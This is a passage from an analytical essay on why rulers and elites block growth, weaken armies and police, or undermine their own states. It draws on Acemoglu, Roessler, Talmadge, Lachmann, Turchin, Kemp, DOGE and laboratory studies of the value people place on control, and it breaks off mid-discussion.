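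Acemoglu and Robinson overstate the Russian case when they write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoe Selo opened in 1837, and Nicholas overruled Kankrin to build another to Moscow, which opened in 1851. But policy did change sharply after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, which fits the prediction about foreign threats. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale, introduced Western-style courts and freed the serfs.

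These rulers had reason to fear industry. Russia's industrial boom ended in a wave of strikes in 1902–03, and revolution followed in 1905. Yet keeping the country backward was also dangerous, as Russia's defeat in the Crimean War had shown, and historians commonly blame the Habsburg Empire's slow growth for its weakness and collapse in the First World War. By resisting industry, these rulers traded some safety from foreign enemies for more safety at home. They probably thought they were protecting the system, by which they meant the monarchy.

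Britain's landowners controlled politics before 1850 but did not resist the industrial revolution, even though it eventually reduced the value of land. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the landowners felt safe. The House of Lords protected their interests, and they kept much of their power into the twentieth century by extending the vote in stages. Many had also invested in trade, so they stood to gain from growth. American politicians, by contrast, faced strong competition. Just before independence, 50–80% of white men could vote, compared with 10–15% of men in Britain, and voters could punish a government that held the economy back.

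Germany is a better test because its landowners changed their minds. In the first half of the nineteenth century the Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, opposed factories in their region and distrusted railways. From the 1850s they accepted industry. Acemoglu and Robinson put this down to a new alliance with industrialists, the "coalition of iron and rye", which made the Junkers secure. But the tariff that sealed the alliance dates from 1879, when German industry had already been growing quickly for more than twenty years. An earlier, looser alliance against peasants and workers may have been enough, but that is harder to verify.

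The Ottoman Empire and China are harder for the model to explain. Their rulers looked extremely entrenched, so the model seems to predict that they would welcome new technology, yet both resisted it. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that these rulers were less secure than they looked. When Sultan Selim III began to reform the army and its finances in the 1790s, established groups felt threatened, and in 1807 they deposed him with a ruling from the chief religious authority. Alternatively, these rulers may have been secure only as long as nothing changed, which corresponds to a high γ in the model.

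Both answers are plausible, but a model with two adjustable quantities can be made to fit almost any country after the fact. Acemoglu and Robinson present the historical part of their work as an interpretation, and they call for numerical measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to new technology. The case studies make it credible that some rulers blocked growth because they feared losing their position. But they don't show how much of the gap between Britain and Russia this explains, since poor schooling or a lack of markets could also have held Russia back.

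### Why nobody can pay the ruler to accept change

If a reform would make a country much richer, the winners should be able to compensate the ruler for any loss and still be better off. Suppose a reform would add 10 a year to national income but leave the ruler worse off by the equivalent of 6 a year, because he would be easier to remove. The citizens could pay him 8 a year to accept it, and everyone would gain. Economists associate this reasoning with Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, regardless of who owns what at the start.

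Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explained why such deals fail in politics. Private parties can take a broken contract to court, but a ruler controls the state that runs the courts. If he keeps his power, he can take the 8 and then take more. If he gives up his power, the citizens have no reason to pay him and he cannot make them. Paying him in full in advance doesn't help, because he could keep the money and still block the reform.

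This is the same commitment problem that undermines promises of immunity. A ruler considering a generous offer to retire has reason to fear later punishment, because Chun Doo-hwan was sentenced to death after he left office.

Acemoglu accepts that a promise between a ruler and citizens can sometimes hold without a court to enforce it. They deal with each other year after year, so each may keep it for fear of how the other would respond. But this works only while cheating isn't too tempting. In his model, the agreement may have to include taxes that discourage investment, because if the citizens produced too much, the ruler would do better to seize all their output at once. The country then stays poorer than it could be, even though both sides keep their word.

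Acemoglu considered whether leaders adopt harmful policies because they are honestly mistaken about what will make their country prosper, but he argued that conflicts of interest matter more in most cases. The Habsburg records partly support him, because Francis I objected to railways for political reasons and would have done so even if he had been convinced they were profitable.

The commitment problem also has some experimental support. In the laboratory study *The Political Coase Theorem*, participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to bind themselves to a promise, even when using them required redistributing political power. The experiment isolates the mechanism well, but its participants had no armies and did not risk prison or exile.

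Some elites have obtained promises of compensation that they could enforce themselves. In the German Empire, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, which in practice let its conservative elite, the Junkers, block national laws against their interests and insist on tariffs to protect their grain. Japan's leaders, who began to industrialise after an American fleet arrived in 1853, later adopted the Prussian constitution and reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite. In both countries, the old elite accepted economic change because it kept enough political power to secure its compensation, but the resulting constitution left a small group in charge.

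### Exchanging the risk of a coup for the risk of civil war

A ruler's fear of being replaced does more direct damage when the people he fears command his soldiers. He needs an army to fight foreign enemies and rebels, but an army that can defeat them can also remove him. Coup-proofing means arranging an army or government so that it cannot overthrow the ruler, which often makes it less effective. Rulers do this by creating a second armed force to watch the first, promoting relatives and purging able officers. Powell (2017) cites studies which found that such measures reduce the likelihood of coups, and others which found that they substantially weaken the military.

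Some rulers go further and shut whole ethnic groups out of government. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) argues that African rulers do this, despite the risk of civil war, because of another commitment problem. Men who seize power together each control part of the armed forces afterwards, and none can be sure that the others won't use their soldiers against him. If one places loyal officers in key posts to protect himself, his partners cannot tell this from preparation for a coup. The ruler then has a reason to remove his partners before they can remove him.

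Roessler tested this with data on which ethnic groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa and his own records of the ethnicity of coup participants and rebels. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them into power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they held top positions in the regime.

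A ruler can gain from this exchange even if the country loses badly. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping his partners carries a 30% risk of a coup and a 1% risk of civil war over three years, and that purging them cuts the first risk to 10% and raises the second to 16%. If rebels remove the ruler in one in four civil wars, his own risk of losing power falls from about 30% to about 14%, while the country's risk of civil war rises sixteenfold. Roessler's estimate is a ratio, which does not by itself show how common such rebellions are.

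The ratio may also exaggerate the effect of the purge, because rulers presumably remove the partners they trust least, some of whom would have rebelled anyway. But exclusion also gives them a strong new reason to fight and takes away the easier option of a coup. A general inside the government can use the troops around the palace, but once he has lost his post he has to raise a rebellion in the provinces.

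Sudan shows how the exchange can harm both the ruler and the state. Omar al-Bashir took power in 1989 with the help of an Islamist movement led by Hassan al-Turabi, which had many supporters in the western region of Darfur. Ten years later Bashir pushed Turabi out. When rebellion broke out in Darfur in 2003, the government could no longer rely on those supporters, and it turned to Arab militias and indiscriminate violence. Bashir later built some of the militias into the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his own army. In April 2019 the force's commander joined the generals who removed Bashir after thirty years in power. In April 2023 the Rapid Support Forces and the army went to war with each other.

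Some rulers share power with their rivals. According to the review *Philip Roessler, Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler found in his 2016 book that power-sharing was more common where the government and its challengers were each strong enough to threaten the other. In those countries rebellion was less likely and coups more likely, as his theory predicts. In his review of the book, Hendrix adds that bringing more groups into government also leaves less for each member of the ruling coalition, which gives the ruler's original allies another motive for a coup.

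One challenge to the theory is that coups and civil wars are not true alternatives. Coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, so a ruler who accepts one danger to escape the other may face both. A purge can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. Harkness points out in *When Soldiers Rebel* that Kenya's only coup attempt came while President Daniel arap Moi was dismantling the ethnically stacked army he had inherited. After he purged the high command, junior officers seized Nairobi airport and the national radio station before loyal units put them down.

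A ruler can purge his partners only if they are too weak or too slow to stop him, so the rulers in the greatest danger may be the least able to do it. Purges would then be most common among fairly secure rulers who see an opportunity, and fear would explain less than Roessler suggests. Still, rulers who depend on a small winning coalition and shut out rival ethnic groups do seem to stay in power longer, so the strategy often works for them.

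### Armies that cannot fight and police who do not protect

Coup-proofing weakens an army through everyday decisions. An officer promoted on merit may become popular with his troops. Large exercises teach units to move together, and commanders who can act without waiting for orders can also march on the capital. Officers who share information freely can fight more effectively, but they can also plot more easily. A ruler who fears a coup therefore has a reason to interfere with promotions, training, command and communication, even though doing so makes defeat more likely.

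*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) compares North and South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran and Iraq between 1980 and 1988. Talmadge argues that authoritarian regimes squander their military strength when they face serious coup threats, while those without such threats and with ambitious aims abroad tend to adopt the effective military practices often associated with democracies. The book also examines changes over time and differences between units of the same army, which the country's wealth, culture or type of government cannot explain.

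Iraq offers the strongest evidence that a ruler knew what he was giving up. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* draws on captured and declassified documents to describe how the Iraqi army fought much better in the last years of the war with Iran than most theories predict for a dictator's army. Saddam Hussein had changed his policies on promotions, training and command after his view of the threats he faced changed. After the war he changed them back, and the army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003. Ignorance of how to run an army would not explain why he dropped methods that had just worked.

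That study is presented as an exercise in developing a theory, so the Iraqi case is not an independent test of it. The countries in each pair also differed in ways other than their fear of coups. South Vietnam, for example, lost most of its American support before it fell in 1975, and might still have been defeated with better army officers.

Dartmouth College's Dickey Center applied the same idea to Russia's early failures in Ukraine, suggesting in a commentary that coup-proofing and corruption might be part of the explanation, though it gave the main credit to the Ukrainians. It raised the same question about China's army, which long had similar problems and which Xi Jinping began to reform in 2015. Bad planning would have produced many of the same failures in Ukraine, so the case adds little to Talmadge's evidence without records of how the Kremlin chose and supervised its generals.

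In some democracies the damage falls mainly on the police. Kleinfeld and Barham (2018), in *Complicit States and the Governing Strategy of Privilege Violence*, argue that some states with capable bureaucracies and elected governments fail to protect many of their citizens because governing factions deliberately weaken the security services and cooperate with violent groups outside the state. The factions do this to keep power, extreme privileges and immunity from the law. As the police become both repressive and useless, citizens turn to private firms, criminals or insurgents for protection. Violence spreads through society, and its origin in government becomes hard to see.

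If state weakness causes violence, as the usual explanation holds, violence should fall as the state grows stronger. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Savage Order Course Guide*, which accompanies Kleinfeld's book, contrasts two parts of the United States after the Civil War. In the American West, death rates were very high at first and fell quickly as government became more capable and young men made up less of the population. In the South, where local governments were complicit in the violence, violent deaths increased as those governments grew stronger. The comparison suggests that government complicity can also drive violence, though the two regions also differed in their history of slavery and in who had just gained the vote.

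The hardest part to prove is that rulers weaken their states deliberately. *'Privilege violence'*, a summary published by KPSRL, a Dutch platform for research on security and law, describes a power structure that "allows or enables" violence in exchange for keeping extreme privilege. Allowing violence does not prove that a politician wants the police to fail, since he or she may only be declining to spend money on poor neighbourhoods. Kleinfeld also limits how far the idea of privilege violence extends, saying in Security Praxis' interview *How does privilege violence explain the world we live in?* that the states of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, are weaker and that their elites change places more often.

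An offer of outside help can distinguish a government that merely lacks money from one run by a faction that depends on weak police. The first should welcome free training and equipment for its detectives and let them investigate whomever the evidence points to. The faction will accept the equipment and then transfer any detective who starts to look into its allies.

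## How competition among elites damages a shared system

The rulers who purged their armies or refused railways made decisions that weakened their states. A state can also decay without any such decision from the top, when each powerful group protects a privilege that does only a little harm by itself.

Suppose a country has ten such groups. Each holds a privilege, perhaps a monopoly or a tax exemption, that brings it 5 a year and costs the country 10. The ten groups share that cost equally, so each privilege costs every group 1 a year. A group that gave up its own privilege would lose 5 and save 1, so every group keeps its own. As a result, each gains 5 and loses 10. Every group would be better off if all the privileges disappeared, but none has a reason to give up its own first. They could agree to give them up together, but would then face the commitment problem, because an authority strong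 enough to enforce the agreement could also use its power against them.

The American sociologist Richard Lachmann, who spent much of his career studying conflict among elites, disagreed that a state is safer with one elite than with ten. Olson's argument for an encompassing interest seems to imply that it is, because a single group that bore all the losses from a privilege would drop it at once.

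### Lachmann on why leading powers decline

In *Elite Self-Interest and Economic Decline in Early Modern Europe* (2003), Lachmann compared Florence, the Spanish empire, the Netherlands and Britain to examine why leading economic powers lose their lead. In each, the dominant elites had built institutions that protected them from domestic rivals and other classes. Those institutions later limited how the elites could respond to foreign competitors.

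His book *First-Class Passengers on a Sinking Ship* (2020) extends the argument to the United States. Lachmann uses "elite" for any group of rulers with its own organisation and the capacity to take resources from everyone else, so in his usage one country can have several elites. Veselinovič (2020), in a review also titled *First-Class Passengers on a Sinking Ship*, sets out the main claim. Since 1492 six empires have been large enough to compete for world dominance, but only the Netherlands, Britain and the United States achieved hegemony, by which Lachmann means a lead that a country has built into the world's finance, trade, production and alliances. Any of four conditions can prevent it:

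- severe conflict among the elites at home
- colonial elites who are too independent
- too little capacity to control the elites of conquered lands
- a single elite that has eliminated all the others

Contrary to Olson, Lachmann found that an elite which takes over both the state and the economy may close them off and stop making the investments that kept the country ahead. The political replacement effect is one way to reconcile the two views, since an elite that owns everything still has reason to fear changes that would bring in new owners.

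### The Dutch Republic

The Netherlands is a good case because its institutions worked very well for a long time. In 1600 the seven provinces had about 1.5 million inhabitants, compared with 10 million in Spain and Portugal and at least 16 million in France. Yet they became the first truly global commercial power, as Julia Adams writes in *Trading States, Trading Places*. *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic* credits this partly to the state, which borrowed heavily, paid the interest from land taxes and excises, and provided military protection, a flexible legal system, schools and poor relief. Until at least 1670, the Dutch state compared favourably with the rest of Europe.

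Power in this state was divided among many groups. The provinces were sovereign, and the assembly of Holland, the richest province, consisted of the nobility and eighteen towns. A small circle of families, the regents, governed each town. War, peace and new taxes required the consent of every province. The East India Company, founded in 1602, had six separate chambers so that merchants in several towns could share in its trade. Under these arrangements, people who distrusted one another were willing to pool their money and ships because each could be sure that the others would not take over.

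Regent families in many towns made similar arrangements among themselves, signing "contracts of correspondence" to share out public offices by rotation. The contracts ended feuds and gave each family a dependable income. They also kept newcomers out and prevented anyone from abolishing a useless post, or spending its income on the navy, without renegotiating the agreement among all the families.

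By 1713, after decades of war with France, interest on Holland's debt took most of the province's tax revenue. In 1715 the Dutch Republic's central treasury ran out of money and closed for nine months. The provinces held a special assembly on reform, where Simon van Slingelandt, the secretary of the Council of State, argued that the Republic needed a central authority able to make every province pay its share. The assembly reduced the army but did not change the constitution, and it broke up in 1717. Before Van Slingelandt could become Holland's leading official ten years later, he had to promise not to try to change the form of government. When the Republic began its next war with Britain, in 1780, it had about twenty ships of the line and Britain had more than a hundred. In 1795 a French invasion and a revolution at home brought the Republic down.

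None of the regents wanted this, but they could hardly claim ignorance, because a senior official had explained the danger to them eighty years earlier. Each town expected the others to carry the burden of dealing with it. In knowing the danger, the regents were unlike the British capitalists who, according to Karl Polanyi, had "no organ to sense the dangers involved" in their arrangements. Payne (2020) opens his review of *First-Class Passengers on a Sinking Ship* with Polanyi's verdict.

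Part of the Dutch decline has a simpler explanation. Britain and France had several times as many people, and both used tariffs and shipping laws to keep Dutch traders out. Even a better-governed republic would probably have lost its lead. The blocked reforms more convincingly explain why such a rich country defended itself so badly.

### The American case

Lachmann argued that the same thing is now happening in the United States. As Veselinovič summarises him, American elites kept to a stable compromise until the end of the 1960s. Mergers and deregulation in the 1980s produced a new set of elites. Each captured the government agencies that mattered to it and used them to win protection from competitors.

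Health care in the United States is the clearest example of how this competition does damage. *We are first-class passengers on a sinking ship* (Lachmann, 2024) reports that the country spent 17.1% of its national income on health in 2013, compared with 11.6% in France, although Americans saw doctors less often and spent fewer days in hospital than people in other rich countries. Insurers employ large staffs to process their own forms. Hospitals hire coders to describe treatments in whatever way pays most, and insurers hire more people to challenge them. Each firm is protecting its own income, and together they have built a system that costs far more than those of other rich countries and performs worse.

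Lachmann applied the same reasoning to the armed forces, in what Veselinovič considers perhaps the most valuable part of the book. He studied generals' careers rather than counting tanks and aircraft carriers. Many generals have close ties to arms manufacturers, and they press for advanced weapons that are useless against insurgents. That would help explain why the country kept failing to achieve its aims in wars against much weaker opponents.

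Payne admires the book but notices a tension. Lachmann defines hegemony as resting partly on the consent of weaker states and groups, yet he sometimes writes as if the leading country's elites could set the world's rules largely as they pleased. The theory also does not explain when a blocked reform can pass. Lachmann partly blamed high medical costs on Congress's refusal to let the federal government negotiate prices. In 2022, however, Congress allowed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to negotiate some drug prices despite fierce industry opposition. And with only three hegemons to study, one of them still declining, nobody can say how often elites in the same position have given way in time.

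### Too many people for too few positions

Lachmann's elites already hold their positions, but Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, is more interested in people who want such positions and cannot get them. He calls a surplus of these people "elite overproduction". They have the money, education or ambition of an elite, and can become a counter-elite that turns against those who hold the top positions. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, for example, had all trained as lawyers.

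The number of disappointed people can grow much faster than the number of aspirants. If 110 people compete for 100 posts, 10 lose. If the number of aspirants doubles while the posts stay the same, 120 lose, which is twelve times as many.

*End Times* (Turchin, 2023) argues that political instability begins with stagnating or falling real wages. The money that no longer goes to workers goes to employers and investors, so more people become rich. Other families see how far ordinary workers have fallen behind and push their children towards advanced degrees. The number of senators, judges and senior partners hardly changes, so competition for those positions becomes harsher. Some of the losers look for support among the many people whose living standards have stalled. Meanwhile, the government takes on debt and loses public trust, which makes it less able to buy off or suppress its opponents.

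Turchin's technical work combines these pressures in an index of political stress, which he calculates by multiplying three components.

| Component | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Popular discontent | Wages that lag behind output per head; a larger share of people in cities and in their twenties |
| Competition within the elite | More elite members per government post; falling elite incomes relative to output per head |
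| Weakness of the state | More public debt relative to national income; less trust in institutions |

The index multiplies its components, so a 50% rise in each more than triples it. A heavily indebted state can stay calm if its elite is small and contented.

Turchin reports that all his main indicators for the United States worsened in the 1970s. The number of households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 66,000 in 1983 to about 693,000 in 2019, while the total number of households grew by only about half. In 2010, the journal *Nature* asked specialists to look ten years ahead, and Turchin forecast a sharp rise in instability by the early 2020s. The mass protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 followed.

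That was a better forecast than most of his colleagues made. It is much harder to tell whether it was right because of the model, partly because ambition is not measured directly. Turchin has to count wealthy households or law graduates instead, but most people with $10 million never run for office. A rise in share and house prices will also increase their number without making any of them more frustrated. Because the index multiplies three components, overestimating each by 20% makes the result 73% too high.

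Evidence from earlier centuries is patchier still, and conclusions can depend heavily on how researchers fill the gaps. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a study of religion and social complexity based on Seshat, a historical database that Turchin helped to found. Other researchers had shown that its conclusion depended on treating missing information as evidence that a belief was absent. The team later published a revised analysis and stood by its main conclusion.

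The timing of American violence is also a problem for the model. Turchin assembled a list of about 1,600 riots, lynchings and other violent events between 1780 and 2010, and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. By 1970 wages had been rising for decades and inequality was low, so political stress should have been low too. Turchin explains that peak with a separate fifty-year cycle, in which people who lived through violence avoid it but their grandchildren have to learn to avoid it again. This cycle should also have produced a peak around 1820, and there wasn't one. Even a good fit would not be very surprising, because the model uses two cycles to explain only three peaks.

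Turchin writes that nothing about his model has been disproved since 2010. But one successful forecast about one country is weak support, especially since the unrest was partly set off by a pandemic and a filmed police killing, which are not in the model. A proper test would require forecasts published in advance for many countries, including calm ones. Turchin also accepts that some societies reached the same point and recovered without a breakdown, so even if his index were accurate, the outcome would still depend partly on what elites decide to do.

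### Competition for status

The competition Turchin describes would ease if there were fewer aspirants or more posts. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks the problem starts with hierarchy itself. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. He calls a society a "Goliath" when some people dominate the rest by force or the threat of it. He argues that Goliaths arise where rulers can seize a storable resource such as grain, monopolise the best weapons and stop their subjects from leaving.

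Status, unlike grain, is relative, so one person can rise in rank only if another falls. A nobleman with plenty to eat still has a reason to build a larger palace than his neighbour's or raise a larger following, and he pays for it by taking more from the people below him. If his neighbour does the same, neither gains rank and the people below them are poorer. Kemp argues that inequality and corruption weaken a society in this way until it collapses under a drought or an invasion that it might once have survived.

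This resembles the ten groups and their privileges, except that the elites cannot enjoy the proceeds because they spend them on outdoing each other. It plausibly explains how a rich ruling class can ruin its own country without wanting to. But great inequality was normal in large agrarian states, including many that lasted for centuries. Inequality may have made them fragile, though it can't by itself explain why one fell in a particular century and another did not. Covering 400 societies with one theory also means treating events as different as the abandonment of a city and a change of dynasty as examples of the same thing.

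Kemp also claims that collapse often left ordinary people better off, and he points out that skeletons became taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Height is a fair measure of childhood nutrition, but it also rises when a population shrinks and the survivors have more land. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins had earlier argued from pottery, coins and roof tiles that material comfort collapsed in much of the former empire, for peasants as well as the rich. Even if Kemp is right about the peasants, the Roman elite lost its estates and offices, so his argument gives elites no reason to welcome a breakdown.

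### People who gain from disorder

Some powerful people may expect to do better out of a breakdown than out of the present order, in which case no level of risk will deter them. In *The Hour of the Predator* (2025), Giuliano da Empoli, a writer who once advised the Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi, argues that the old governing class of lawyers, diplomats and economists owed its influence to rules and procedures, while a new kind of politician gains by acting too fast for anyone to apply them. Technology magnates have also prospered by moving before regulators could. On this view, both groups now have an interest in breaking the old rules.

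Da Empoli has met many of the people he describes, and his book describes their behaviour well. But he supports his claim with scenes and historical parallels, so readers cannot tell how many politicians or magnates fit it. People who want to break the same rule can also disagree about what should replace it. In February 2025, the economist Dani Rodrik wrote in Project Syndicate that he expected the financiers, economic nationalists and technologists around Donald Trump to come into open conflict because their agendas were incompatible. Trump and Elon Musk did quarrel publicly that June over a tax and spending bill, but the wider coalition survived, and by November the two men were dining at the same White House table.

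Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, looked for a link between technology wealth and democratic decline. Technology billionaires rose from 3% of the world's billionaires in 2001 to over 13% in 2024, and over the past decade democracy scores fell in the ten countries with the most billionaires. Germany and Canada have many billionaires but stable democracies. Naudé suggests this is because their fortunes come mainly from older industries, whereas digital platforms give their owners more control over what people see. But Russia's billionaires made their money largely from oil, gas and metals, and its democracy fared far worse than America's. Any two things that change steadily over the same years will be correlated, so the trends in these ten countries don't establish that one caused the other.

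The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) measured the wish for disorder directly in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*. They define the need for chaos as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. They ran eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants. Their scale measures how far people agree with seven statements, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things."

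Most people report little need for chaos. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average in a socially diverse sample of 1,004 adults was 0.17, although a minority scored much higher. Participants also read real rumours about Democratic and Republican politicians and rated their belief in them and willingness to share them. A rise of one standard deviation in the need for chaos was associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in willingness to share the rumours and about 7 in belief. High scorers were willing to share rumours about their own party as well as the other. When Petersen and colleagues asked why, people with the lowest scores gave strongly partisan reasons, with gaps of about 35 points between Democrats and Republicans. Among those with the highest scores, the gaps disappeared, and supporters of each party wanted to mobilise people against both.

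People who would take risks to gain status scored higher on the need for chaos, but mainly if they also felt lonely or placed themselves low on a ten-step ladder of social standing. Among people who placed themselves at the top, this link disappeared. Feeling that one was losing one's own place in society predicted the need for chaos more strongly than feeling held back did. Feeling that one's group was losing its place did not predict it once the researchers accounted for personal losses, and if anything went with a slightly lower score.

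The surveys sampled the general public, not ministers, generals or company heads, and someone who tells a pollster that he wants to burn everything down usually has no means of doing it. The ladder result suggests that people who feel secure at the top have little desire for chaos. The result on loss seems to fit Turchin's counter-elites better, because they often believe that someone has taken away a position they deserved, but this is a guess until somebody surveys them. The studies also rely on what people said they would do at one point in time, so they cannot show that losing status causes the attitude. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* describes a later study, also observational, which concluded that the roles of partisanship and chaos were "perhaps more nuanced" than earlier work had suggested.

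### The Department of Government Efficiency

The best recent test of da Empoli's claim is the US Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, through which President Trump and Elon Musk, the world's richest man, set out together to change how the federal government works. Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and scheduled it to end on 4 July 2026. The order gave it the modest task of modernising federal software to make government more productive, but Musk, who led it in practice until the end of May 2025, had spoken of cutting at least $2 trillion from the federal budget.

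DOGE's staff gained access to payment and personnel systems across the government, cancelled contracts and grants, and pushed agencies to dismiss employees. The most drastic cuts were at USAID, the foreign aid agency. In March the secretary of state said that the government had cancelled 83% of its programmes, and in July the State Department absorbed what remained.

According to the government's personnel office, about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, which reduced the workforce by roughly a tenth. DOGE caused only part of this reduction, since the White House budget office and agency heads also wanted cuts, and some of those who left would have retired anyway.

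DOGE had little visible effect on total federal spending, which rose by about 4% in the 2025 financial year, to about $7 trillion. DOGE claimed to have saved more than $200 billion, but Politico checked $32.7 billion of its claimed contract savings in August 2025 and found that the real figure was closer to $1.4 billion. DOGE had often counted the most an agency could have spent under a contract instead of what it was likely to spend.

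Dismissing staff was never going to save much. The government spent about $271 billion on its civilian employees in 2022, so dismissing a tenth of them would save roughly $27 billion a year, or about 0.4% of current spending. Most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest. Saving $2 trillion would have required cutting those, which DOGE could not do without Congress.

The effect on services was mixed. The tax agency had lost about a quarter of its staff by mid-2025, which is likely to reduce its revenue from audits. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, lost thousands of employees but reported shorter telephone waits by the end of the year, though its average excluded time spent waiting for a callback.

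DOGE's defenders say the government badly needed a shock. They can point to the Government Accountability Office, a non-partisan auditor, which estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Until 2025, workers processed federal employees' retirement papers by hand in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, and DOGE's staff helped move the process online. Defenders also argue that earlier reformers consulted everyone and changed very little. In December 2025, Musk called the effort "somewhat successful" and said he would not do it again.

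*Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy* (Metcalf and Young, 2025) argues instead that the changes served to increase the personal power and wealth of technology elites, and that talk of AI gave cover for the destruction of public institutions. On this view, the AI systems did not have to work, because broken ones could still support the pretence of fixing government. The paper offers this as an interpretation and gives no figures on staff or spending. The suspicion is reasonable, since Musk's companies had contracts with, or disputes before, several of the agencies that were losing staff. But his car company's profit fell by 71% in the first quarter of 2025, amid protests against his role, which counts somewhat against the idea that the changes were meant to enrich him.

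Two early reversals suggest that DOGE's leaders did not want disorder for its own sake. In February 2025 the government dismissed up to 350 people at the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, then withdrew nearly all of the dismissals within about a day. Musk told the cabinet that DOGE had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention work and quickly restored it, although some health officials disputed that it had fully resumed. People who wanted a breakdown would not have hurried to correct these mistakes, which look like carelessness by people who did not understand the work they were cutting.

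The evidence of intent is stronger for the civil service as a whole. In a private speech in 2023, which ProPublica later obtained, Russell Vought said that he wanted federal officials to be "traumatically affected" and to dread going to work. Vought became Trump's budget director in 2025 and continued the cuts after Musk left. He regards the permanent bureaucracy as an obstacle to the elected president, so he meant to weaken it in order to strengthen the presidency. Vought would say that this restores the constitutional system.

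DOGE also attacked a state that was already in poor condition. In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, the law professor Sitaraman (2025) argues that since about 1970 the American state has been losing its ability to act rationally and lawfully, deliver benefits, restrain private wrongdoing and reform itself. He lists fifteen causes, some of them decades old. He therefore rejects both the view that Trump is an exception and the view that Republicans damage the state while Democrats repair it. His argument has some support from the size of the workforce, since the federal government had about as many civilian employees in 2024 as in 1970, although the population had grown by two-thirds.

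Sitaraman admits that his starting date is arbitrary, and starting near the moon landings makes almost any later period look like decline, but his strongest argument doesn't depend on the date. An administration can dismiss experts in a day. A president who regrets the cut can restore the budget within a year, but may wait a decade for the replacements to gain the same experience. A government that alternates between cutting and rebuilding will therefore lose ground even if both parties work equally hard. State and local governments, charities and companies also rely on federal programmes, so the damage can spread through them.

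## Whether people want control for its own sake

Most of the leaders described so far had an obvious reason to want power, such as staying out of prison, protecting an income or strengthening the presidency. It is harder to tell whether any of them also enjoyed power for itself, because in public life power nearly always brings money, safety and influence over policy. Economists have tried to isolate this enjoyment in laboratory experiments that measure how much people will pay for control that brings them nothing else.

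### Power as a means, an end and a protection

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell contrasted a man who enters politics to get certain laws passed with one who wants only personal success. The second man "adopts whatever programme seems most likely to lead to this result" (quoted in Gomez-Martinez and Herz, *Who wants Power?*, 2025).

Thomas Hobbes suggested another motive in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that all people have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", but he did not put this down to greed alone. He argued that a man who would be content with moderate power may still need more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has.

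People who want power for its own sake accept different risks from people who want it for another purpose. A politician who wants power in order to pass a law has little reason to endanger the state, because a collapsed state could not enforce the law.

A politician who enjoys ruling will hold on to office even if it costs him money and someone else would govern better, so he will accept a poorer country. But if the state collapses, he has nothing left to rule. His desire for power should therefore make him more careless about the country's prosperity than about its survival.

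A person who wants power for protection cares mainly about how much power other people have. He may accept a high risk of breakdown until he feels safe. His precautions can also frighten the people he fears, as happened among the African rulers and their partners Roessler studied.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, gave people a chance to earn more by handing a decision to someone else. A principal and an agent had to choose one of 36 cards. One card was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, one paid both a small amount, and the rest paid nothing. All but the small-payment card lay face down. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the cards, and paying more increased that chance.

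The principal started with the right to choose the card and could give that right to the agent before either of them searched. An agent who had the right searched harder, because nobody could overrule him. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, and her own favourite paid her 40. A principal who cared only about money would always have delegated in those versions, since she lost little from the agent's choice and saved on her own search.

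Principals delegated 35.5% of the time in one of these versions and 42.7% in the other, although those who delegated earned about 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who kept control. Misjudgement explains only part of this reluctance. Fehr and colleagues asked the principals how hard they expected the agents to search. Based on those expectations, delegating would have earned the principals more in 68% and 92% of the cases where they kept control. The reluctance also persisted with practice. In a fifty-round session with a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

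The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated, found their own best card and then saw the agent choose a different one. In the next round, they were less likely to delegate than principals who had delegated and found nothing, although the agent's card paid the same in both cases. This looks more like Hobbes's wish for protection than a love of command. Fehr and colleagues also suggest that principals wanted to avoid regretting their decision, which would explain why many agents without the right to choose did not search at all.

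The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich, who earned about $35 each in the main sessions. Keeping control changed the odds as well as who decided, so some of them may have kept it because they disliked a particular gamble. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) addressed this by measuring how much each person valued the gambles apart from control. Principals, again students, first stated the minimum effort they would require from an agent before delegating a decision. At exactly that effort, a principal should have been indifferent between delegating and keeping control. Each option then amounted to a lottery with known odds, and the principal later put a price on both lotteries with no agent involved.

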